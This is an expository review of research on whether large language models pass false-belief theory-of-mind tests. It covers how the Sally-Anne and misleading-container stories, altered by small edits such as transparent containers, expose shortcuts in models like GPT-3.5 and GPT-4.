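# Do language models grasp intention? Failures and later successes on slightly altered theory-of-mind tests

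## False-belief tests, intention and two kinds of alteration

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then ran many experiments on it with children. In the 2020s, researchers began giving written versions of these experiments to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

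The results have been hard to interpret. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved written versions of two standard children's tests. Later that month Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a detail or two in the stories, and the model answered incorrectly. Newer models handle many altered stories but still fail on some. The dispute matters beyond the tests because judgements of harm and deception depend on what a person intended, and working that out takes theory of mind.

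### The two classic tests

Both tests are false-belief tasks. Each consists of a story in which a character believes something false, followed by a question about what the character believes or will do.

The better-known story, called the unexpected transfer task, is about two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally hides a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she didn't see the marble move. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original version in 1983, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it the Sally-Anne form in 1985.

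The unexpected contents task uses a misleading container. A child looks at a crayon box, says it holds crayons, then opens it and finds candies. The experimenter asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The correct answer is crayons.

The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Sally knew where the marble was, a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by naming its real location. When her belief is false, that strategy gives the wrong answer.

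Young children also seem to follow this strategy. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children of two and a half gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have been wrong only half the time. Children reached 50% correct at about 44 months and were reliably above chance from 48 months. Each further year of age multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9, which takes a child from 50% at 44 months to about 75% at 56 months. Results did not differ significantly between the two tests, or between asking where the character would look and asking what the character would think. Children were just as bad at reporting their own earlier mistake about the crayon box.

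de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, likewise put the milestone at four or five. Some experiments that track where infants look had suggested a much earlier understanding, but many laboratories have since failed to reproduce them.

### True-belief controls and shortcuts

Suppose a child has learned the rule "name the place where the object is not". The child can then answer the Sally-Anne story correctly every time without thinking about Sally. A rule like this is a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers on familiar items without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

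Language models can pick up shortcuts from their training text, which contains many stories and many facts about where things usually are. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give an example in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks tend to be in kitchens.

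The standard safeguard is a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the facts. For example, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box, and anyone who always answers "basket" gets it wrong. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, a paper on nonverbal tests for brain-damaged patients, describes a set of 24 video trials. Four of them are true-belief trials, included to detect patients who have learned to choose the box opposite the one the woman in the video points at.

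According to Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, psychologists first used these true-belief controls to check that three-year-olds who failed the false-belief story could follow the plot, and they could. Surprisingly, children start to fail the true-belief version at about four, just when they start to pass false-belief tasks, and they keep failing it until they are about eight.

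One explanation, from the psychologist William Fabricius, is that children of this age have no real concept of belief and use a shortcut. They reason that someone who cannot see the object does not know where it is and will therefore look in the wrong place. In many true-belief stories the character watches the move, leaves and comes back to closed containers, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Schidelko and Rakoczy argue instead that the question misleads children. Everybody in the room saw where the object went, so when an adult asks where the character will look, the child suspects a trick.

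They tested this on 165 children aged four to seven. In the most informative condition, the story had two characters, one who knew about the move and one who did not, so the experimenter had a sensible reason to ask about both. The rule "people look where the thing is" gives the wrong answer for the ignorant character, and "people who cannot see it go wrong" gives the wrong answer for the informed one. The children mostly got both right. Fabricius replied that the youngest children had scored no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that this count includes children who had failed an ordinary false-belief task beforehand. Among those who had passed one, every age group was at least 75% correct. They concede that this analysis was formally exploratory, but it still looks like the better reading of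 the data. It also matters for testing machines, because a wrong answer on a control may point to a shortcut or may only mean that the question was odd.

### Belief, desire and intention

An intention is what an agent is trying to bring about, as distinct from what the agent believes, what the agent wants and what actually results. On her way back from the walk, Sally believes that the marble is in the basket. She wants to play with it, and she also wants her supper. She intends to fetch the marble because she has settled on doing that, but she finds the basket empty. An ordinary desire, even a strong one, lacks this commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with stressing it.

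Neither classic test includes a question about intention. In the Sally-Anne story, the child is told that Sally wants to find her marble and only has to work out what she believes. De Villiers and de Villiers note that babies distinguish intentional from unintentional actions in their first year, about three years before they pass a false-belief task. A good score on Sally-Anne stories therefore does not show an understanding of intention.

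False-belief tests are still relevant to intention because people often have to infer an aim from a belief. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* (Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues, 2022) uses a story about two friends in a bar. Valerie has to drive home and asks Cindy to order her a cocktail without alcohol. Valerie drinks the cocktail Cindy orders, then crashes on the way home because she is not fit to drive. In one version Cindy thought the drink was non-alcoholic, and in the other she thought it was alcoholic. The drink and the crash are identical, but the crash is an accident in the first version and the result of an attack on Valerie in the second, and people punish Cindy accordingly. The text never states what Cindy was trying to do, so readers have to infer it from what she believed and what Valerie had asked for, and they might reasonably wonder whether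 Cindy was malicious or just careless.

Knowing what a person believes does not always settle what they intend. Philosophers discuss a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern who keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He foresees that the people inside will drink the poison, but he does not want that and is not trying to bring it about; he is trying to earn his pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry nevertheless holds that he poisons them intentionally. So "did he intend the harm?" and "did he harm them intentionally?" can have different answers, and the wording of a test question matters more than it seems to.

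Deception has the same structure. According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. A politician who wrongly but sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is mistaken but has not lied. A true statement can also be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, which he is sure is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. Philosophers dispute every clause of this definition, but on any version close to it, comparing a statement with the facts is not enough to show that it was a lie.

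### How researchers test a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are often shorter than a word.) Developers make it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing.

This gives researchers two ways to run a test. One is to read the probabilities directly, as Kosinski did. In his contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski followed the story with an unfinished sentence, "She believes that the bag is full of", and looked at the probabilities for the next word. By Ullman's account, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" 99% and "popcorn" 0%. When the unfinished sentence had Sam open the bag and look inside, it correctly gave "popcorn" 100%.

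Researchers can instead let the model write an answer. The program draws a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, so careful researchers ask it many times and report the share of correct answers.

Written answers also let a model use a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. For the popcorn bag, the steps might be that Sam cannot see inside, has only the label to go on, and will therefore expect chocolate. Writing these steps can change the answer because the model predicts each new word from the text so far, including what it has just written. Users had to ask earlier models for such steps. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They train it by reinforcement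 learning, in which the model attempts many problems and whatever led to a right answer is made more likely. A written answer is the fair test for such a model, because reading off the next word straight after the story would cut out the steps it relies on. Those steps need not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

### Alterations that change the answer and alterations that do not

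In the best known of Ullman's edits, the popcorn bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so "chocolate" is no longer the right answer, but GPT-3.5 still gave it. In another edit, Sam cannot read, so she has no reason to think the bag contains chocolate.

These are answer-changing alterations, small edits that change the right answer. An answer-preserving alteration, such as an extra space or an unrelated detail, should make no difference to the answer. The title of Ullman's paper calls the edits "trivial", which is true of their wording but not their content, because all eight variations in the paper change the right answer.

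The literature often blurs this distinction. In one of the eight alterations, a friend whom Sam trusts tells her beforehand that the bag holds popcorn, and GPT-3.5 again answers chocolate. Ullman concludes that the model's reasoning is "sensitive to small irrelevant perturbations". But the friend's advice is highly relevant, and the model failed to change its answer when it should have. Hu and colleagues similarly describe models as sensitive to changes that would not affect people, and give a change in an object's material as their example. But people should change their answer when the material goes from opaque to transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, more exactly describes the edits as removing the character's false belief. The transparent bag is therefore similar to the true-belief control.

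Ullman accidentally made one alteration that left the correct answer unchanged. An early version of the paper reported that GPT-3.5 failed the transparent-bag story on a further prompt, about which food Sam loves eating, but the text contained a stray double space. With the double space, the model favoured chocolate, at 53%; with a single space, it favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%.

A test needs both edits that change the correct answer and edits that leave it the same, because either kind alone can miss a fault. A model that always answers with whatever is on the label would pass the original story and any version with new names, new foods or typing errors, but it would fail once the bag is transparent and Sam can see into it. If a model instead switched to the other option whenever a story looked unfamiliar, it would pass the transparent-bag version for the wrong reason and fail when the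 only change was a double space.

Alterations that change the correct answer are the more important test of whether a model grasps intention. The two versions of the cocktail story differ only by a "not" in the sentence about what Cindy thought. A model that ignores that word will confuse the accident with the attack, even if stray spaces don't affect its answers.

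## Experiments that alter false-belief stories

### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski's test used 40 new stories, 20 about misleading containers and 20 about moved objects. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study wrote them in August 2021. New stories reduce the risk of contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The models in the study were trained on text gathered before September 2021, so their training data is unlikely to have included these stories, although it probably included the Sally and Anne story.

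Early versions of the preprint *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported scores of 40% for OpenAI's first GPT-3 from May 2020, 70% for a version from January 2022, 90% for GPT-3.5 from November 2022 and 95% for GPT-4 from March 2023. GPT-3.5's score was similar to published results for seven-year-olds.

Those versions included each false-belief story and its mirror image, in which popcorn and chocolate swap places, but no true-belief controls, so a program that followed the rule "the character is always wrong" would have scored 100%. After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski reworded the stories and added three controls to each. The retitled preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), describes the full design, and the 2024 journal version, which has the same title, has the same headline scores.

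The story about a popcorn bag labelled "chocolate" has three controls. In the first, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before she reads the label. In the second, the label correctly reads "popcorn". In the third, a cousin phones to tell Sam that the bag holds popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes her cousin.

The moved-object stories have matching controls. In the original, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. In the controls, John stays during the move, or Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket.

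Each task therefore has eight stories: four originals and a mirror image of each. After every story, the model completes two sentences, one about where or what the object really is and one about what the character believes. A model solves the task only if it gets all 16 completions right. Someone tossing a coin for each answer would solve about one task in 65,000.

GPT-4 did well on the popcorn task, where its answers depended on what Sam had and had not seen. Kosinski had it finish a sentence in which Sam phones a friend to say what is in the bag, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the false-belief story it wrote "chocolate" every time. It switched to "popcorn" in 88.5% of runs when Sam had looked inside, and in more than 99% when the label was correct or the cousin had phoned. Kosinski also gave it the story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which states only that the bag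 is full of popcorn, GPT-4 completed the sentence about Sam's call with "popcorn". "Chocolate" became more likely once the false label appeared, and became certain once the text stated that Sam did not look inside.

### What the controls did to the scores

GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, with 90% of those about containers and 60% of those about moved objects. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, as did GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model released in March 2023. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 5%, and the small or older models solved none.

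Rewording the stories therefore lowered GPT-3.5's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%, although the test was nominally the same. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75% over both changes. Kosinski takes this as evidence that superficial patterns had helped the older models and that GPT-4's answers are robust.

GPT-3.5's fall to 20% after the controls were added doesn't by itself show that it had been using a shortcut, because a task counts as solved only if every completion is right. Each task had four completions before the controls and 16 afterwards. Suppose GPT-3.5 made mistakes at random, at the same rate on every completion. If it got all four right on 60% of tasks, it would get all 16 right on 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of them, or 13%, which is below its actual score. This estimate is rough, since mistakes within one story probably cluster. Showing that GPT-3.5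 used a shortcut requires looking at which wrong answers it gives.

The comparison with children is also unreliable. Kosinski took the children's scores from a meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, in which children did not have to get 16 answers right to earn one point. Schidelko and Rakoczy also describe how children between about four and eight often fail true-belief stories, so six-year-olds might score much lower than 75% on Kosinski's full test. "The level of a six-year-old" is best read as a rough measure of performance on the false-belief stories alone.

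In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that published Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that his controls were meant to exclude simple rules. They ask for further controls of the kind used with animals, for instance to rule out associative learning, in which a subject has merely learned which things tend to go together. One limitation of Kosinski's controls is that the character learns the truth in plain ways, by opening the bag and looking or by being told. A model could learn to react to "looks inside" or "tells him" and still have trouble when it has to work out what the character can see.

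### Ullman's eight variations

Ullman worked from the first version of Kosinski's preprint, which did not yet include controls, and tested only GPT-3.5, the best model in that version. Ullman used the same method with one container story and one moved-object story, and made four changes to each.

The container story is about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Ullman wrote four altered versions, in which the bag is transparent, Sam cannot read, a trusted friend tells her the truth, or Sam herself fills the bag with popcorn and writes the label. In all four, Sam has no reason to think that the bag holds chocolate.

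In the cat story, the first change replaces the basket and the box with a glass chest and a transparent plastic box, so John can see the cat when he comes home. In the second, the cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, in plain view, and John looks around the room. In the third, Mark tells John by phone that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. In the last, both men come home and the question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

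Each story had two questions. In the bag story, one was about what Sam believes is inside, and the other, which stated that she was delighted with her find, was about which food she loves eating. In the cat story, the questions were about where the man thinks the cat is and where he will look for it. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the answer that fits the original story. That answer is wrong in the rows below the two original rows, so a high number there means the model made an error.

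| Story | Old answer | Question about belief | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag, original | chocolate | 99% | 82% |
| Bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| Trusted friend told her the truth | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Moved cat, original | basket | 98% | 98% |
| Containers are transparent | chest | 94% | 90% |
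| Cat is on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | basket | 97% | 94% |
| Question is about Mark | basket | 99% | 54% |

The changes hardly affected GPT-3.5's answer to the belief question. It gave the old answer a probability of at least 87% every time, whereas a reader who was merely confused by the changes would have divided the probability between the answers. One would expect this pattern from a shortcut such as answering with the label whenever a story has a bag, a false label and a question about belief.

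In the second column, "chocolate" dropped from 82% to 36% when the bag was transparent, and "popcorn", the right answer, became the top prediction at 58%. So the sentence about transparent plastic did affect the model's predictions, at least when the question did not mention belief. This result is fragile, since the stray double space in Ullman's earlier version was enough to make "chocolate" the top prediction again.

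The same tendency appears in seven of the eight altered stories in the table, where the change shifted the second answer more than the answer about belief. When asked where Mark would *look*, for example, the model was nearly undecided, but when asked where he *thinks* the cat is, it gave the wrong place a probability of 99%. Wellman and colleagues found no such gap in children. The words "believes" and "thinks" may themselves trigger the standard false-belief pattern, because so many stories in the training text use them just before revealing that somebody is mistaken. Ullman did not test this, and eight stories are too few to settle it.

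Ullman also noticed that the model was more likely to go wrong when Sam read the label at the end of the story. GPT-4 may have a slight form of the same weakness. In Kosinski's control where Sam looks into the bag and then reads the false label, "chocolate" came up in 11.5% of runs, but it almost never came up when the cousin's correction was last.

Some of the stories have flaws. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, "popcorn" is no better an answer than "chocolate", so a model can fairly be faulted only for being 98% sure of chocolate. The cat stories keep the original's statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which is hard to reconcile with a phone call telling him what was about to happen. In the last version, the statement also covers Mark, who knows what he did with the cat. On a charitable reading, the wording is partly to blame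 for the failures on the cat stories. The stories about the transparent bag and the bag that Sam filled herself don't have these flaws.

The larger weakness is the sample. Ullman reports trying more cases than the paper lists but does not give a failure rate. The paper leaves out a large test set because developers could train on it and make it useless. But Kosinski fairly objects that eight stories built from two of his 40 tasks cannot show how often a model fails. He adds that a model might fail the transparent-bag story simply because it lacks knowledge of what transparency implies.

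### Ullman's edits applied to all forty stories

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) applied each of Ullman's edits to Kosinski's stories wherever the edit made sense. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) One author wrote each altered story and another checked it. The full set had 183 items, including the originals and some true-belief stories. The models chose from written options after seeing one worked example of the format.

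GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on the original moved-object stories and 83.3% right when somebody told the character about the move. It got none right in either of two other versions, one with transparent containers and one with "in" changed to "on".

This fits well with Kosinski's results for GPT-4, although the two studies seem to disagree. In his controls for these stories, John is present when the cat is moved, Mark tells him about it, or the cat stays where it was, and none of them has a glass chest. GPT-4 could use the information that John had been told something, but it failed when it had to infer from a box's material, or from a preposition, that John would see the cat as soon as he walked in.

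Surprisingly, older models did better than GPT-4 on these edits. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 got 66.7% right with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on", while GPT-4 got none right in either case. When the question was about the character who had moved the object, the older model scored 93.8% and GPT-4 scored 68.8%. Across all 183 items, GPT-3.5 answered 79% of questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 75%.

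A model that tends to name the place where the object really is will fail many of the original stories but pass nearly all the altered ones, in which the character knows the truth. The older models' success on the altered stories therefore doesn't show that they understood glass better. As models got better at the original stories, they may have switched from naming where the object is to naming where it was, and only the second habit fails on the altered stories. A score on altered stories means little unless the same model can also pass the originals.

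There are other reasons for caution. The samples are small (71.4% is five out of seven, or ten out of 14). The chat models sometimes answered "both" or "none of the above", which matched neither option. For the container stories, the paper inconsistently lists transparent containers both among the edits on which newer models improved and among those on which they got worse. The zeros for GPT-4 come only from the moved-object stories.

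Shapira and colleagues also adapted 30 stories from an older computer-generated collection, in which characters enter and leave rooms and some of them see the object being moved. GPT-3.5 always gave the object's real location correctly and nearly always gave its original location correctly, but it answered only 62% of the simple questions about characters' beliefs correctly.

One of their examples shows how strongly the familiar story can influence ChatGPT's answer. Natalie puts a ring in box A while Michal is in the room with her, and Michal then moves it to box B without either of them leaving. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. It had added the absence that the Sally-Anne story normally includes.

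### Which kinds of edit do the damage

All of Ullman's edits change the right answer. Testing whether that matters requires comparing them with edits that do not change it. A group in Bonn built a set of stories that partly allows this comparison.

For *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024) wrote seven new base stories, four with containers and three with moved objects, and altered each in up to ten ways. That gave 68 stories and, with Kosinski's 16 questions for each, 1,088 questions. They first tested four open models, which anyone can download. Transparent containers barely changed the scores of three. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, scored 73% with and without them. But the models rarely answered all 16 questions about a story correctly. Llama 2 and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, each did so for three of the 68 stories.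 Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did so for one, and the fourth model, Vicuna, for none.

The favorable average in the first of these results is misleading, because only two of the 16 questions are about the belief that the edit is supposed to change. A model could get both wrong every time and still score 87.5%. Of the other 14 questions, eight are about what is really in the container, and six belong to the versions where the character looks inside or learns the truth.

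In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) separated those two questions from the rest and added two stronger models, Llama 3 and Databricks' DBRX. The table shows the average over the six models, first when they answered directly and then when prompted to write a chain of thought.

| Edit | Example | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
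| None | | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Transparent container | The bag is see-through | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Changed preposition | The mangos are on the box | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Uninformative label | Charlie cannot read | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Late label | Charlie filled the box himself | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Other character | The question is about someone else's belief | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Automatic change | Green mangos ripen and turn red | 55.7% | 43.6% |
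| Unrelated information | Other objects stand next to the bottle | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Past pattern | The bag has always held sweets | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Conclusion from sentiment | A gift card hints at a favourite sweet | 37.6% | 25.5% |

Adding unrelated information is the only edit that clearly preserves the correct answer, and it barely changed the average, from 67.2% to 66.7%. Making the container transparent and changing the preposition both change the correct answer, and they lowered the average by about 28 and 34 points respectively. All three edits make the story look different from the textbook version, so if unfamiliar wording were the main problem, the unrelated information should also have lowered the average noticeably.

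The two answer-changing scores are also below 50%, which is about what confused models would score by guessing between the two objects or places. A score of 33% suggests that the models often gave the answer to the original story. The score for the unreadable label is harder to interpret, because a character who can neither read the label nor see inside has no particular belief about the contents. Nickel and colleagues allowed "unknown" as a state of belief, and with a third possible answer, guessing would presumably score less than 50%.

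Most of the group's own edits fall in between. In one, a gift card hints at chocolate truffles but the box contains licorice. The character still has a false belief, but the model has to infer it from what her parents know about her tastes. These edits mostly test whether a model can work out a belief from an unfamiliar kind of evidence. The average score fell on these too, though by widely different amounts.

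The averages over six models hide large differences between them. Llama 3 shows the clearest contrast between edits. It got every original story and every story with unrelated information right, but only 43% with transparent containers and 20% with the changed preposition. Mixtral fell from 93% on the originals to 7% with transparent containers, but it also fell to 64% when the only change was unrelated information, which should have been harmless. The average for that edit stayed level because other models improved on it.

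Vicuna showed the opposite pattern. It scored 27% on the original stories and 69% with transparent containers, the best of the six. A model that mostly names what is really in the bag would produce this result. This supports the suspicion about the older GPT models that a model can pass an altered story by ignoring the character's point of view.

Each percentage for a single model is based on at most 14 answers, drawn from seven base stories. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3 is about 22% to 67% with transparent containers and 74% to 100% for its perfect score on the original stories. That drop is probably real, but a ten-point gap between two rows is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging over the six models helps less than it seems to, because they were all tested on the same few stories.

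Although the paper appeared in 2026, the six models it tested are from 2023 and 2024. Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not control the format of the reasoning steps, and commercial models because others could not reproduce the results. They also did not test people on the stories, so the table does not show which edits would also confuse human readers.

### Writing out the steps

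A chain of thought could plausibly help here, since the task is to follow a belief through a story. Nickel and colleagues showed each model one example and had it write down, after every sentence, what the character believed at that point. For a bag of sweets labelled "vegetables", the correct entries are "unknown" until the character reads the label and "vegetables" after that.

The average score on the original stories rose from 67.2% to 89.6%. Most of the gain came from Vicuna, which rose from 27% to 82%, and Yi, which rose from 43% to 100%. Scores rose by 25 points on stories with a lying sister and by 12 points on stories with unrelated information.

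When the models wrote out their steps, their scores on the transparent-container stories rose by less than five points, and the gap between these and the original stories grew from 28 points to 46. Scores fell by 8 to 12 points on the stories with the changed preposition, the unreadable label, the ripening mangos and the gift card. On this evidence, prompting the models to write out their steps mainly made them better at the standard story.

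Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail has less influence as the model writes more intermediate steps. If the second sentence states that Charlie cannot read, and the model then writes a line about his belief after each of six more sentences, it may have mentioned the label much more recently than the fact that he can't read it. This would explain the results for the unreadable label and the mangos. It fits less well with the story of the lying sister, where the steps helped most even though the model also has to keep track of a background detail, her habit of lying.

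The researchers also checked the steps themselves against handwritten lists. A chain counted as correct if it went through the right beliefs in the right order, even if it skipped repetitions. The correlation between correct chains and correct answers ranged from 0.31 to 0.58 across the six models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. So when a model got the answer wrong, its steps were often wrong too, and there was a particular sentence at which it lost track. However, Mixtral improved with a chain of thought even when the chain was wrong, which suggests that something other than the reasoning was helping.

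In Shapira and colleagues' tests of GPT models on other social-reasoning questions, performance also depended on how the models were asked. On one set, GPT-4 scored 79% when it simply picked an option and 72% when it reasoned first. On another, it scored 70% when it picked an option and 73% when it reasoned first. None of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason, so the results apply only to reasoning that a user requests and can't be extended to models with that training.

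### Robots and a label nobody can read

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the Sally and Anne story with descriptions of a robot's behaviour and asked GPT-4 how a human observer would see it. They used 20 situations, covering five settings and four kinds of behaviour. In one, a robot has to take a block to a place on either its left or its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left. GPT-4 is asked whether the robot's plan is "legible", meaning that the observer can tell from the movement which goal the robot is pursuing. This is close to a question about intention, though the definition in the prompt gives the model much of what it needs to answer.

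GPT-4 did well on the unaltered versions. The researchers then made two edits. In one, the robot carries a label reading "Not a Legible Agent". The label should make no difference because the observer cannot read, but GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of behaviour. In the other, the observer cannot see the robot, so the right answer becomes "can't say". GPT-4 gave that answer in one of the 20 situations.

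The second result agrees with the earlier findings on edits that change the answer. The first seems to contradict the finding that unrelated information does little harm, but the label names the answer that the model has to avoid, and it is irrelevant only because the observer can't read it. To ignore it for the right reason, a model has to work out what the observer learns from looking at it, which GPT-3.5 failed to do for Sam. A model can ignore a truffle lying next to a bottle without this reasoning. The older models seem able to handle irrelevant details but struggle when they have to decide whether a piece of information reaches the character.

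The results on the plain versions also need some caution. The researchers wrote the answer key themselves, and when they asked 100 people the same questions, 69% to 74% of the answers in each setting matched it. Agreement was as low as 30% in one setting on whether a plan was "explicable", meaning in line with what an observer would expect. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same question ten times and counted changes in its answers against it, but they had set the randomness to its maximum, where such changes are not surprising.

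To see whether people cope with the edits, the researchers showed 20 participants a video of a real robot stepping left with its block. 90% judged the plain version correctly, and 85% did so when the robot had a label in print too small to read. When the video was blurred so that participants could not see what the robot was doing, 75% chose "can't say". This test covered only one of the 20 situations, and watching a blurred video is easier than reading a full description of a robot's movements and then imagining someone who cannot see them. The researchers also gave frames from the blurred video to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It correctly answered that it could not see the robot acting, but still got the question about the robot's plan wrong.

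## Why models fail the altered stories, and how people do on them

GPT-4's wrong answers about transparent containers have several possible causes. The model may not know what transparency implies. It may know this but not apply it to the character, or it may be completing the familiar story without following anyone's beliefs. A score on altered stories doesn't show which cause is responsible. The score is also hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same stories, and the early studies mostly assumed that people would get them right.

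### Supplying one missing step at a time

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the point where GPT-4 goes wrong. Their method, SCALPEL, takes a story that a model fails and adds one thing that a reader would normally work out alone. If accuracy rises, the model had probably not been working that thing out. (The name stands for "Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae".)

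The researchers started from the transparent-container stories that Shapira and colleagues had adapted from Kosinski's. In one, a transparent container of ice cream in a freezer is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted with her find. The model has to complete "She loves eating" with "ice cream" or "jam". The right answer is "ice cream", because Anna can see what is inside. Each model answered 14 such scenarios 20 times each, so every percentage in the table is based on 280 answers. The researchers cut answers off at 30 tokens, which left the models almost no room for a chain of thought.

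| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| The container is "see-through" | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |
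| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27.1% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7% |

GPT-4 initially scored 20.4%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was favouring the label rather than guessing. Adding that anyone can see inside the container did not change the score.

That result counts against a popular explanation. *Understanding Large Language Models* suggests that the inference is harder for models because they learn about the world only from text and have never seen a transparent bag. Kosinski also suspected that models don't know enough about transparency. But if GPT-4 had failed only because it didn't know that people can see through the container, telling it so should have helped.

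Stating that Anna looks at the container raised GPT-4's score to 40.4%. GPT-4 still scored 36.1% when she looked first and read the label afterwards, so the gain did not come only from mentioning the container last. The score jumped to 89.6% when the story also stated that Anna recognises what is inside, and GPT-4 did better in 13 of the 14 scenarios.

The successful sentence also makes the story longer, puts more words between the label and the question, and mentions Anna's mental state. Pi and colleagues therefore added two control edits. In the first, Anna recognises what the container *says*. The story is about as long as before and the verb is the same, but GPT-4 scored only 27.1%, so extra length and distance from the label cannot explain the jump. In the second, Anna *visualises* what is inside. This refers to her mind without stating that she has identified the contents. GPT-4 scored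 55.7%, so mentioning a mental state accounts for some of the improvement but leaves 34 points unexplained.

Neither control is quite neutral. Recognising what is written on the container draws attention back to the word "jam", which may be why GPT-4 did worse on this version than when Anna simply looked. Someone who looks at a transparent container and visualises its contents has presumably seen them. Pi and colleagues also designed these two edits after seeing the main results, but had preregistered the others. Still, a gap of 34 points on 280 answers is too large to be due to chance.

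No edit adds only that the character sees the ice cream, the step between looking at the container and recognising what is inside. GPT-4 may have missed that looking at a clear container means seeing into it, or that seeing ice cream means recognising it. The first seems more likely, because GPT-4 usually answered correctly in Kosinski's control where Sam looks inside the popcorn bag, although the story never stated that she recognised the popcorn. That is only one story, with a different question, but it suggests that GPT-4 could infer knowing from seeing once the text made the seeing explicit.

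Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 reached only 54.3% on the version that repaired GPT-4's answers, little better than chance. The added sentence leaves hardly anything to infer about Anna's belief, yet the model still answered "jam" almost half the time. GPT-3.5 had likewise ignored the trusted friend in Ullman's story. Pi and colleagues could not examine it further because OpenAI had withdrawn this version of GPT-3.5 before they ran their two controls.

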